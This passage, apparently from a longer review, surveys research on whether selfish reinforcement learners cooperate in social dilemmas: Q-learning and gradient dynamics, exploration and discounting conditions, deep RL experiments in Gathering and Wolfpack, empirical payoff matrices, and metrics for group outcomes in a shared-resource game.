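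The long cooperative phase occurs because the agents seldom correct their estimates of what defecting is worth. In this run, the estimates for both actions started around zero, with cooperation slightly ahead. An agent that mostly cooperates mostly updates its estimate for cooperating, which climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting against a partner that cooperates would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but the agent would have to defect many times to learn this, since each try corrects only 1% of the error. At temperature 1, once the estimate for cooperating is 10 points higher than the estimate for defecting, the agent defects about once in 22,000 rounds. Goll and colleagues call such a phase metastable, meaning that it looks permanent but isn't an equilibrium. The phase did not occur when they started the agents with high estimates, which fall with experience.

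The oscillation also comes from lagging estimates. Suppose agent 2 almost always defects and its estimate for cooperating is too low. It corrects this estimate slowly because it seldom cooperates. Once the estimate catches up, agent 2 cooperates more, which makes both of agent 1's actions more valuable. Agent 1 has mostly been defecting, so its estimate for defecting rises first and it nearly stops cooperating. Agent 2 then earns less, so its estimate for defecting drops quickly and it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats. A high γ makes the lag worse. With γ at 0.8, a lasting change of 1 in an agent's reward eventually moves both of its estimates by 5, so the rarely updated estimate has a larger gap to close. At temperature 1, the rest point becomes unstable when γ exceeds about 0.75.

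The simpler equation may therefore match Q-learning well in one game but not in another. Tuyls and Parsons had illustrated the link with a Q-learning run that closely followed the equation's arrows, but they used Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game.

ε-greedy, the other common way to explore, makes a random choice now and then. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, analysed it for all two-player, two-action games, again in the limit of very small steps. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0, two such learners never converged. They averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 per round, far more than the 1.0 that learners using a form of gradient ascent got from mutual defection.

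The learners do so well, even though defecting always gives a higher payoff, because they update their estimates for the two actions at different rates. With ε at 0.1, an agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time. Suppose both agents are defecting and all their estimates are 2. Against this partner, defecting is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 and cooperating is worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so both estimates are too high. The estimate for defecting falls at a rate of 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81. The estimate for cooperating is further from the true value but falls at only 0.05 × 1.85 ≈ 0.09. Defection soon looks like the worse action, and the agent switches to cooperating. If both agents do this, their estimates for cooperating rise towards 2.85, and they keep cooperating until they learn from their rare defections that defecting gives a higher payoff. This takes longer when ε is smaller.

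The agents rarely switch at the same moment, which produces a cycle of four phases named by Wunder and colleagues. In "peaceful cooperation", both agents cooperate. In "aggressive war", one of them discovers defection and drives down the other's estimates. "Domination" mixes mutual cooperation with one-sided defection. In "rebellion", the dominated agent defects in turn, after which both usually return to cooperation. The cycle is chaotic and never repeats exactly. It also depends on the starting values. By their formula, if all the estimates fall below about 1.2 while both agents defect, the estimate for cooperating falls faster than the one for defecting, and the agents defect for good.

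Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, give an exact condition for the simpler case where both ε-greedy learners start with identical estimates. They use the donation game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. (The dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 point for each player in every round.) Learners with high enough initial estimates keep cooperating at a high rate if ε < 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.42 for b = 3 and c = 1. At ε = 0.1, their formula gives cooperation in about 92% of rounds. They call this state a "pseudo-equilibrium" because it depends on too little exploration and biased estimates, and they do not consider it the kind of cooperation they are looking for.

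That judgement is fair if the question is whether cooperation benefits the agents. For a purely descriptive question, it matters less why they cooperate. Someone who wants to predict what two Q-learners will do over the next hundred thousand rounds may need to know about the long transient phase rather than the rest point they would eventually reach.

### Learners who can reciprocate

The learners described so far cooperate with the same probability whatever their partner did last. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, by James Wolfe and Joshua Plotkin, instead gives each learner a probability p of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, called reciprocity, and a probability q of cooperating after the partner has defected, called forgiveness. Always defecting is (p, q) = (0, 0), always cooperating is (1, 1), and tit-for-tat is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat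 always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Both p and q stay between 0.001 and 0.999, so there is always a small chance of error and the first round has no lasting influence.

The learners play the repeated donation game and improve their strategies by gradient ascent. To see which way the gradient points, let r = p − q for the partner, so that r measures how strongly the partner responds to the agent's last move. If the agent cooperates in a share x of all rounds, the partner cooperates in a share q + r·x. The agent's average payoff is then

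b(q + r·x) − c·x = b·q + (b·r − c)x

Cooperating more raises the agent's payoff if b·r − c is positive, that is, if the partner's r exceeds c/b. This factor appears in the gradients for both of the agent's own probabilities, p and q, so they either both rise or both fall.

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the values in the main simulation, the threshold is 0.5. A partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 has r = 0.8, so the factor is +0.3. Always cooperating with this partner earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per round, and always defecting earns 0.1. A partner with p = 0.6 and q = 0.3 has r = 0.3, so the factor is −0.2. Always cooperating with this partner earns 0.1 per round, and always defecting earns 0.3. Partners who ignore the agent's last move have r = 0, so the factor is −c. With c = 1, this is the constant disadvantage of 1 that made cooperation die out under the replicator equation.

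Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners. In every step, each learner played the repeated game against the whole population and took one gradient step on its average payoff. The starting strategies were drawn uniformly at random from all combinations of p and q. Every learner in one population had a learning rate of 0.2, while the rates in the other varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average.

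The population with equal rates ended in universal defection, with payoffs near zero. The population with varied rates approached generous tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to 0.5. At that point each learner earned 0.499 per round, almost as much as the 0.4995 earned in a population that always cooperates.

### Why slow learners matter

With random strategies, r starts at zero on average in both populations. This is well below the threshold, so every learner at first lowers both its p and its q. In the first step, a learner that begins at Tit-for-Tat lowers its p by about 0.06 at the fastest learning rate and by less than 0.002 at the slowest.

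Fast learners therefore soon become near-unconditional defectors. A learner's p matters only after its partner has cooperated, which the fast learners now hardly ever do. Against a population of unconditional defectors, a learner's q falls 999 times as fast as its p. Slow learners that began with a high p have kept most of it up to this point, and from then on they lose forgiveness (q) but very little reciprocity (p).

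Eventually every learner's q reaches its minimum. The outcome then depends on the distribution of p, and a few highly reciprocal learners have a large effect. Once two of them start cooperating, they can continue for a long time, so each gains a lot by responding to the other even more reliably. By the paper's formula, one partner with r = 0.95 outweighs about 180 unconditional defectors for a learner with the same r, but fewer than two for a learner that always defects. The highly reciprocal learners therefore move first, towards full reciprocity and then towards more forgiveness. The defectors follow once enough of their partners reward cooperation.

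Forgiveness stops rising near q = 0.5, where r has fallen to exactly c/b. A learner facing such partners earns the same whatever it does, so the gradient vanishes. If its partners became more forgiving, the learner would earn more by exploiting them.

Two further simulations separate the slow learners' role from the other differences between the populations. In both, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The varied population still went on to cooperate when given equal (and sufficiently low) rates, and the other population still ended in defection when given varied rates. Varied rates matter early on because they preserve reciprocity that would otherwise disappear. They cannot create it, so they would not help a population that started without any highly reciprocal members.

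The mathematical support is stronger for the collapse into defection than for the move to generous tit-for-tat. One theorem gives a condition on the distribution of p under which the population must end in defection, and the equal-rate population met it by step 1,900. Another gives a condition for the move to tit-for-tat, but it applies only to learners whose q cannot leave its minimum. In the simulation, the varied population's q rose before that condition held, so only the simulation supports its arrival at generous tit-for-tat. That population was still drifting slowly when the main run ended.

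Varied rates also help populations recover from disturbances. The paper proves that a population with equal rates never returns to generous tit-for-tat after a shift that lowers everyone's r. In 500 simulations with random disturbances, populations with varied rates regained full reciprocity every time, while populations with equal rates never did.

Adding a little random noise to each learner's updates also brought a population with equal learning rates to a state like generous tit-for-tat, although an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended up defecting. At low enough ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation in learning rates led to cooperation, and in populations of only ten, varied rates gave mixed results.

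McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, had found a different way for selfish learners to avoid mutual defection. Their learners were just as selfish, but they met in random pairs, one pair at a time, and learned only a little from each encounter. Such a population can reach the highest possible average payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where fixed pairs do badly. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners all update at once against everybody, and equal-rate learners fail under those conditions. Wolfe and Plotkin also cite a 2023 paper by Barfuss and Meylahn, who found that random fluctuations in individual learning raised cooperation among reinforcement learners that remember one round. The result that selfish gradient learners end up defecting thus seems to depend more on fixed pairs, or on populations whose members are too much alike,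 than on selfish learning itself.

### Valuing the future

The memoryless Q-learners above had more trouble converging with γ at 0.8 than at 0, and they had no more reason to cooperate. A player who cares about the future has a reason to cooperate only if its current action affects what it faces next. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* works out how much agents must value the future to cooperate when their actions do have this effect.

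Suppose that two players of the donation game both follow "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperating if they both chose the same action in the last round and defecting otherwise. A player who defects once saves c. In the next round both players defect, so the player loses b − c, and after that both cooperate again. Defecting doesn't benefit the player if c < γ(b − c), or γ > c/(b − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, γ must exceed one half. The other conditions come from the same comparison between what a player saves by defecting now and what it loses in the next round.

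| Setting | A defection saves | It costs, one round later | Cooperation is stable if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same partner, win-stay, lose-shift | c | b − c | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Changing partners, who see a player's reputation with probability v | c | v·b | γ·v > c/b |
| Two players whose benefit drops from b₁ to b₂ for a round after any defection | c | b₁ − b₂ | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) |
| Group of k sharing a fund, whose multiplier may drop from m₁ to m₂ | c(1 − m₁/k) | c(m₁ − m₂)/k on average | k < m₁ + γ(m₁ − m₂) |

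(In the last case, γ(m₁ − m₂) must also be at least 1, or the members won't restore the fund once it has degraded.)

Geng and his co-authors prove that cooperation is stable under these conditions for ε-greedy Q-learners and for one other family of learning rules. Agents' estimates that are already close to the right values stay close. Mutual defection can be just as stable, but in their simulations, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents that started by defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift.

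The paper attributes the escape from defection to chance. Its agents updated their estimates from batches of 64 observations, and a small sample can be misleading enough to push a learner from one stable state to another. In a Stag Hunt designed to test this, all agents started at the defecting equilibrium, and they moved to cooperation faster when the batches were smaller. For large batches, theory predicts that the escape rate falls exponentially with batch size, so doubling the batch roughly squares a rate that is already small. Agents that average over a lot of data before each update would therefore be slow to leave a bad equilibrium.

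### How much exploration

A companion paper by much the same group, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studies the effect of exploration when cooperation can be beneficial. The agents are actor-critic learners, which store a policy directly and use separate estimates to improve it. They also get a bonus for keeping their choices random, and its size plays the same role as the temperature in Boltzmann exploration.

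In the dilemma with environmental feedback, two players play a donation game with benefit b = 5 and cost c = 1 while the environment is prosperous. Any defection degrades the environment. In the degraded state, neither player earns anything, and the environment recovers with a probability of only 5% per round, whatever the players do. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, cooperating is much better against a reliable cooperator, since a single defection forfeits many rounds of payoffs. Against a reliable defector, cooperating only loses 1 point, because the environment will degrade anyway. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can therefore persist.

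With weak exploration (a temperature of 0.5), the players reached cooperation from only about half of all starting points. At 1.5, they reached it from every starting point considered. Under the game's payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice for two players with equal policies once each cooperates more than about 48% of the time in the prosperous state. Moderate exploration keeps would-be defectors cooperating often enough to pass this point, after which the incentive leads them to cooperate. At temperatures of 3 and 5.5, the pull towards random choice also weakened cooperation.

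More exploration thus helped here, although it destroys the pseudo-equilibrium of the one-shot game. The effect depends on whether cooperation benefits the agents. Exploration keeps them trying alternatives, which undermines cooperation that survives only because they have not tried defecting enough, and saves cooperation that they would find worthwhile if they tried it together.

### How far a proof about a small game reaches

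A proof can settle questions that no simulation of finite length can. The stability analysis shows that Goll and colleagues' two learners had not learned to cooperate for good, although anyone who watched them for a million rounds would have concluded that they had. A proof also has explicit conditions, so one can ask whether a particular market or laboratory meets them, for example whether γ exceeds c/(b − c) there.

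But the proof is about the equation, which may not fit the learners. Researchers noticed only in 2010 that the standard equation for Q-learning did not fit the algorithm. Assuming a small step size, simultaneous updates and an exactly known gradient simplifies the mathematics, but each assumption can change the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin, for instance, give each learner the exact effect of any small change in strategy on its payoff against 2,500 others. They say they don't know how learners that sample only a few opponents would fare.

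The set of policies available to agents is also an assumption, and possibly the most important one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is certain to die out if agents cannot respond to previous moves. If they can respond to the opponent's last move, the outcome depends on how diverse the learners are. There is no obvious reason to expect a further expansion of the policy set to matter less. Wolfe and Plotkin note that some strategies that also respond to the player's own last move are extortionate, and these might alter the critical phase in which nobody forgives.

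Most of these models also make cooperation a single action that an agent can try by accident. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating may take dozens of coordinated steps, and according to the exploration paper, more randomness in each step could disrupt such behaviour instead of helping agents discover it. Equations for richer settings have developed slowly. When Bloembergen and colleagues classified the known results in 2015, they found none for games with both changing states and continuous actions. To find out how learners with large neural networks behave in such environments, researchers mostly have to run them.

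## Simulation evidence from deep reinforcement learners in Gathering and Wolfpack

In a 2017 study, Leibo and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learners in two small computer games, Gathering and Wolfpack. The agents start out acting at random and learn only from images and rewards, so they have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. The study brought the descriptive question into deep reinforcement learning, and researchers still use both games.

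### Two games and their learners

In Gathering, two players walk around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. The players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a player from the game for a fixed time. Nobody gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

In Wolfpack, two players (the wolves) chase a third (the prey). When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, gets a reward. A wolf that makes the capture alone gets r_lone. If both wolves are within the radius, each gets a larger reward, r_team. The idea is that scavengers can steal a carcass from one wolf more easily than from two.

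Each learner has its own deep Q-network. At every step, the network receives a colour image of the agent's surroundings, 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It then estimates the value of each of eight actions: moving in one of four directions, turning left or right, shooting, or standing still. The default network has two hidden layers of 32 units. It has no memory, so the agent's choice depends only on what it currently sees.

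Each agent uses the Q-learning update, but its estimates all depend on the same network weights, so correcting one estimate also shifts the estimates for similar images. The agent also learns from random samples of stored experience, not just from the latest step. By default, the store held an agent's last 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The discount factor γ was 0.99, and the exploration rate ε fell gradually from 1 to 0.1. In Gathering, Leibo and his co-authors trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

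### What the environment did

The Gathering experiments measured aggression by how often agents fired the beam while both were in play. They varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a player was removed from the game after two hits. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When aggression changed later, it nearly always increased.

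A rough calculation shows why both factors matter. Suppose an agent collects c apples per step while its rival is present and c + d while the rival is away. It needs k steps to find the rival and hit it twice, during which it collects nothing, and the rival then stays away for N steps. Shooting increases the agent's discounted reward if

d γᵏ (1 − γᴺ) > c (1 − γᵏ)

If apples are so scarce that the rival takes half of them, d equals c. With k = 10 and γ = 0.99, shooting is then worthwhile if the rival stays away for at least 12 steps. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, d is zero and shooting is never worthwhile. (The calculation ignores the rival's own shots.)

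In Wolfpack, Leibo and his co-authors counted how many wolves were within the capture radius at each capture. The average rose with the ratio of r_team to r_lone and with the capture radius. The effect of the reward ratio is good evidence that the wolves learned to hunt together. The effect of the radius is weaker evidence, because a larger radius makes more captures count as joint even if the wolves move as before. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

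*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) measured cooperation in hunting without a capture radius. One, two or three predators chased a prey in an open square, and all the animals were independent deep Q-learners. When the predators could accelerate as fast as the prey, a single predator caught it 99% of the time, so there was little to gain from cooperation. When the predators were limited to 80% of the prey's acceleration, a lone predator rarely succeeded, and larger groups succeeded more often.

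Two slow predators hunted differently depending on who got the reward. When each was rewarded only for its own captures, both chased the prey, and the time they spent in each location correlated with the prey's at 0.83 and 0.78. When both were rewarded whenever either caught the prey, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01, because one predator chased and the other blocked the prey's escape. With three predators, success rates were about the same with and without shared rewards. The predators could use the edges of the square and one another's chases to trap the prey even when they were competing for it.

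### When a Markov game is a social dilemma

To say that agents in Gathering face a social dilemma, one needs a definition that works for policies. Leibo and his co-authors start with a cooperative policy π_C and a defecting policy π_D. Let V(π, π′) be the total discounted reward that a player expects from some starting state if it follows π and its partner follows π′. The four payoffs are then

- R = V(π_C, π_C)
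- S = V(π_C, π_D)
- T = V(π_D, π_C)
- P = V(π_D, π_D)

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game with more than one state and two disjoint sets of policies, the cooperative policies Π_C and the defecting policies Π_D. Starting from at least one state, policies from the two sets must yield payoffs that meet the same four conditions as a matrix-game dilemma.

A researcher sorts the policies by choosing a measure of social behaviour, α(π), and two thresholds, α_c and α_d. In Gathering, α can be the rate of firing. A policy is cooperative if α(π) < α_c and defecting if α(π) > α_d. Suppose α_c is 2 shots per 100 steps and α_d is 10. A policy that fires 5 times per 100 steps is then neither. The definition leaves this gap because cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree.

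Whether a game counts as a sequential social dilemma therefore depends partly on which thresholds and measure the researcher chooses.

### From trained agents to a payoff matrix

Leibo and his co-authors estimated the four payoffs by having trained agents play each other. The result is an empirical payoff matrix. For Gathering, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train agents where apples are plentiful and removal is short, and put their policies in Π_C. Train others where apples are scarce and removal is long, and put theirs in Π_D.
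2. Choose the apple regrowth time and removal time of the game to be analysed.
3. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, and match them against each other in that game.
4. Enter the rewards in the corresponding cells of a two-by-two table.
5. Repeat with new draws until the average in each cell settles.

In practice, they sorted policies by training conditions rather than by explicit thresholds. For Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from environments with a large capture radius and group bonus, and the defecting ones from environments where both were small.

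"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" classified each matrix by greed, T − R, and fear, P − S. Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. There was greed because an agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. There was fear because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had the apples to itself, while two aggressive agents typically removed each other in turn, so each had some time alone with them.

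Wolfpack yielded all three classic dilemmas, depending on the radius and the bonus: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (greed without fear) and Stag Hunt (fear without greed). Greed might arise because a wolf that never waits can still get the team reward if its partner stays close, and fear because a wolf that waits may lose the prey to a partner that doesn't. In both games, some settings were not dilemmas.

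An empirical payoff matrix depends on how well policies perform with unfamiliar partners, because its mixed cells pair agents trained separately in different environments. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested how much this can matter by training several pairs of independent learners under conditions that were identical except for the random seed, then exchanging partners. In Laser Tag, where players score by tagging each other, the exchanged pairs earned 34% less than the original pairs on the smallest map and 72% less on the largest. In a version of Gathering without tagging, they earned only 0.3% less.

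The payoff for mutual cooperation in Gathering is probably reliable, because peaceful agents mostly pick apples. The other three payoffs involve shooting and dodging, which agents may have learned to do only against the partner they trained with. These payoffs are the right ones for predicting what would happen between strangers, but they may be misleading about a pair that has learned together.

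### What the agents' own settings did

Leibo and his co-authors also changed the learners and left the games as they were.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher discount factor | More shooting | More lone captures |
| Larger store of experience | Less shooting | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger network | More shooting | Fewer lone captures |

In Gathering, shooting takes time now and brings extra apples later, so an agent has more reason to shoot when its discount factor gives future rewards more weight. In the rough calculation above, an agent with γ at 0.9 should never spend ten steps removing its rival, however long the rival would stay away. When apples were very abundant, though, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to shoot.

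The paper does not explain the same effect in Wolfpack. One might expect the opposite, since a wolf that gives more weight to future rewards should be more willing to wait for its partner.

Whether caring about the future leads to defection depends on which behaviour brings the delayed reward. In Gathering, a defector gives up apples now to get more later. In the repeated games of Geng and colleagues, a defector gains now and loses later, so cooperation is stable only if agents value the future enough.

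The outcome can also depend on the agents' initial behavior. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018), Q-learners in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma reached a highly rewarding pattern only when the discount factor was above a critical value. In this pattern, each agent cooperates in one of the two states. As the discount factor rose further towards 1, the agents cooperated less often. When they instead started by choosing at random, they did not come close to this pattern at any discount factor.

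The effect of stored experience is harder to interpret. Leibo and his co-authors compared the default store of 100,000 steps with one of a million. They suggested that extra experience of a rival helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming, and that it gives wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate. But a larger store also contains older experience, from when the other agent behaved differently, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of older data.

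This finding does not contradict Geng and colleagues' result that smaller batches help learners leave mutual defection, because Leibo and his co-authors used "batch" to mean the whole store of experience, not the observations behind a single update.

### Why a payoff matrix misses the effect of network size

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for a general audience by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), reported that agents with larger networks shot more in Gathering at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, however, larger networks led to more cooperation.

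Their explanation is that defection is harder to learn in Gathering and cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack. To defect in Gathering, an agent has to find its rival, line up a shot and hit it twice. It also has to connect the extra apples it gets later with the shots it fired earlier. A peaceful agent can almost ignore its rival, although perfect cooperation would require the two not to go for the same apple. In Wolfpack, a pack hunter has to take account of both its partner and the prey, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner. A larger network can represent more complicated policies, which makes the harder behaviour easier to learn in each game.

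An empirical payoff matrix doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Its four numbers are the payoffs to policies the agents have already learned. Each policy becomes a single action, so a Q-learner playing the matrix game can try "defect" as easily as "cooperate". A modeller could make the action that is harder to learn in the original game rarer at the start, but would need that game to find out which one it is. When Gathering and Wolfpack both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a researcher with only the matrices would therefore have no reason to expect network size to have opposite effects in the two games.

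The explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The authors compared only two network sizes, and they inferred the difficulty of each behaviour from the rules of the game. A more direct test would keep the network fixed and make shooting easier, for example by requiring one hit instead of two.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, came closer to such a test with a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents could catch a stag together for 25 points each or pick a plant for 2. An agent that met the stag alone lost 1 point. Eight versions of the game kept these rewards but varied whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moved at random or towards the nearest agent. The agents were again independent learners, but used proximal policy optimisation,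 a method that adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change.

The agents mostly learned to hunt together in five versions and almost always foraged in the other three. The stag moved at random in all three of those, which presumably made it harder for two agents to reach it at the same moment. But randomness alone does not explain the result, because agents learned to hunt in one version where the stag both started and moved at random, yet foraged in another where only its movement was random.

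The agents could hunt in the three difficult versions. Yasir and colleagues first trained them without any reward for plants, then restored that reward, and the agents kept hunting often enough to earn much more than foragers do. The researchers then used the hunters and foragers to compute empirical payoff matrices by the 2017 method. The table gives the first player's average payoffs. The last column, calculated from those payoffs, shows how often the partner must hunt for hunting to be the better choice.

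| Random features | Both hunt (R) | Hunts, partner forages (S) | Forages, partner hunts (T) | Both forage (P) | Hunting is better above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Stag's movement, agents' starting places | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| Stag's movement, all starting places | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

All three matrices are Stag Hunts that strongly favour hunting. Mutual hunting has a higher payoff than mutual foraging, and it is also risk-dominant by the usual definition, because R + S is greater than T + P. An agent that thought its partner equally likely to hunt or forage would do better to hunt. Yasir and colleagues instead call mutual foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, since a forager avoids the worst payoff.

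Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners that rarely explore move from defection to cooperation more often than the reverse when playing such a matrix game. The grid agents kept foraging even when Yasir and colleagues trained them for 12 times as long and searched for better settings. This contrast supports the 2017 argument that a matrix can be a poor guide to what agents will learn. But Yasir and colleagues computed matrices only for the three versions in which agents foraged. Their broader conclusion, that versions with the same matrix can lead to quite different strategies, relies on the rewards for stags and plants being the same in all eight versions.

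### Later versions of the games

Researchers have mostly rebuilt Gathering and Wolfpack with different rules for their own purposes. O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021), in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used Wolfpack to train agents whose cooperativeness a user can adjust after training. They reduced the grid from 20 by 20 squares to 16 by 16 and let the agents see all of it. They found it unclear how the prey had behaved in the 2017 version, so they made theirs move at random. The prey's movement could matter a good deal, since wolves gain little from cooperating if either can easily catch the prey alone, as Tsutsui and colleagues found with faster predators.

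Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) published code for both games with their ETH Zürich student project, *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so, six years after the original study. In their Gathering, one hit removed a player, and apples grew back in random places. They used a different learning algorithm and had to give their agents memory, because networks that processed only the current image failed to learn an effective policy, whereas the 2017 agents had learned to catch prey without memory.

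*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has language models write the players' policies for a version of Gathering with a much larger map and about 120 places for apples. Both apples and players return after 25 steps.

None of these projects repeated the 2017 comparisons of discount factors, amounts of stored experience and network sizes, so the evidence for their effects still comes mainly from the original experiments.

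### From the grid to real conflicts

In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo and his co-authors wrote that models like theirs could eventually be used to test policies and might help people understand and control the economy, traffic and the health of the planet. They described their agents as approximating *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

That description fits poorly with the paper, in which the agents represent habit and have bounded rationality, and with the results. A perfectly rational agent would shoot whenever shooting increased its total reward, however hard that was to learn, but these agents shot less when their networks were smaller. If the model applies to real conflicts at all, it applies to those in which people or animals slowly acquire habits by trial and error.

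The agents' lack of memory also limits the comparison. An agent in Gathering that returns after being shot has no record of the attack, so it cannot retaliate. Nor can it hold back because its rival has been peaceful. It can respond to the rival's past behaviour only by slowly changing its policy over many episodes. In the mathematical models of repeated dilemmas, selfish learners had a reason to cooperate only if their partners responded to what they did. People competing for a scarce resource can remember, threaten, bargain, divide up territory or leave. With memory, the agents might have settled into truces or feuds, and the 2017 results do not show which.

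Fighting in Gathering is also unusually safe. Shooting takes time but carries no risk of injury, and a removed player always comes back unharmed. A longer removal makes an attack more valuable to the attacker, and the only added danger is that the rival shoots first. In a real conflict, more destructive weapons may deter an attack because the attacker expects to suffer too. The finding that longer removal leads to more aggression should therefore not be applied to real conflicts without further evidence.

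The finding about scarcity is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that a rival's absence leaves more food for the attacker and that the attacker learns to act on this. But the experiments show only that scarcity can have this effect, and how strong the effect is in Gathering depends on settings with no obvious real counterpart, such as the size of the network.

Tsutsui and colleagues did more to connect their simulation with nature. They found several similarities to real hunts, such as that lions and chimpanzees also divide roles, and that individual hunters mostly keep to one role but sometimes exchange it. The researchers also had ten men control the prey with a joystick against the trained predators, and groups of predators again caught it more often than single ones. This tests whether the predators' policies work against unfamiliar prey, but not whether real predators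 learn by anything like deep Q-learning. The researchers also wrote simple rules by hand, based on the distances between the predators and the prey. Predators following these rules behaved much like the trained ones without learning anything, so similar hunting behaviour is weak evidence about how an animal came to hunt that way.

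## How a group outcome is measured and traced to the learning rule

A designer choosing between two learning rules can rank them by the reward they earn. For someone studying what a rule does to a group, total reward is only one fact about the outcome, and low reward for every agent is still a finding. Researchers therefore have to measure group behaviour directly, as Leibo and colleagues did when they counted shots and joint captures. They also have to show that the learning rule, rather than chance or an overlooked setting, produced the behaviour.

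### Four social outcome metrics

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) proposed four metrics for a game in which agents harvest apples from a shared stock and can use a beam to put each other in time-out. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode and Rᵢ agent i's total reward in that episode.

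- Efficiency is the group's reward per step: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards: S = Σᵢ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a reward.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − total steps in time-out) / T.

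Suppose four agents collect 10, 20, 30 and 40 apples in 1,000 steps. Efficiency is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The differences within the six pairs of agents are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100. The double sum counts each pair twice, so equality is 1 − 200/(2 × 4 × 100) = 0.75. If one agent took all 100 apples, efficiency would still be 0.1, but equality would fall to 0.25.

Equality can never fall below 1/N under this formula, so the lowest possible score depends on group size. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use N − 1 instead of N, which gives a monopoly a score of 0 and changes the 0.75 above to 0.67. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, divide peace by N, which makes it a share of agents. Scores from different papers are comparable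 only if the papers use the same formula.

Each metric can also mislead when read alone. When Wei and his co-authors trained two selfish learners in a harvesting game, the pair scored 0.99 on equality because both had helped to strip the map. They collected 0.49 apples per step, against 0.72 for agents designed to value each other's rewards. Each figure comes from a single run. Sustainability depends only on when rewards arrive, so a steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500 and one that exhausts the apples by step 400 scores about 200, but a group whose members each pick one apple at step 900 scores 900. Peace doesn't count shots that miss or threats that keep others away.

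Equality measured within one episode doesn't show whether the same agent always wins or the agents take turns winning. If one agent collects 100 apples and the other collects none, and they swap roles every episode, equality is 0.5 in each episode but 1 when each agent's apples are totaled over any two consecutive episodes.

### A commons that learners ruin and then restore

Perolat and colleagues studied what independent deep Q-learners do to a shared resource that can run out. They cited the descriptive agenda of Shoham and colleagues, although they were asking the conditional question of 2017. The networks were as small as those in Gathering. Each apple was worth 1 point. The chance that an apple regrew in an empty spot depended on the number of apples within two squares: 10% per step with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If agents stripped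 a patch completely, it stayed bare until the next episode. An agent hit by the beam was out of play for 25 steps, but neither the shooter nor the target gained or lost points directly.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. This control shows that the learning rule can produce restraint when the agent gets the whole benefit.

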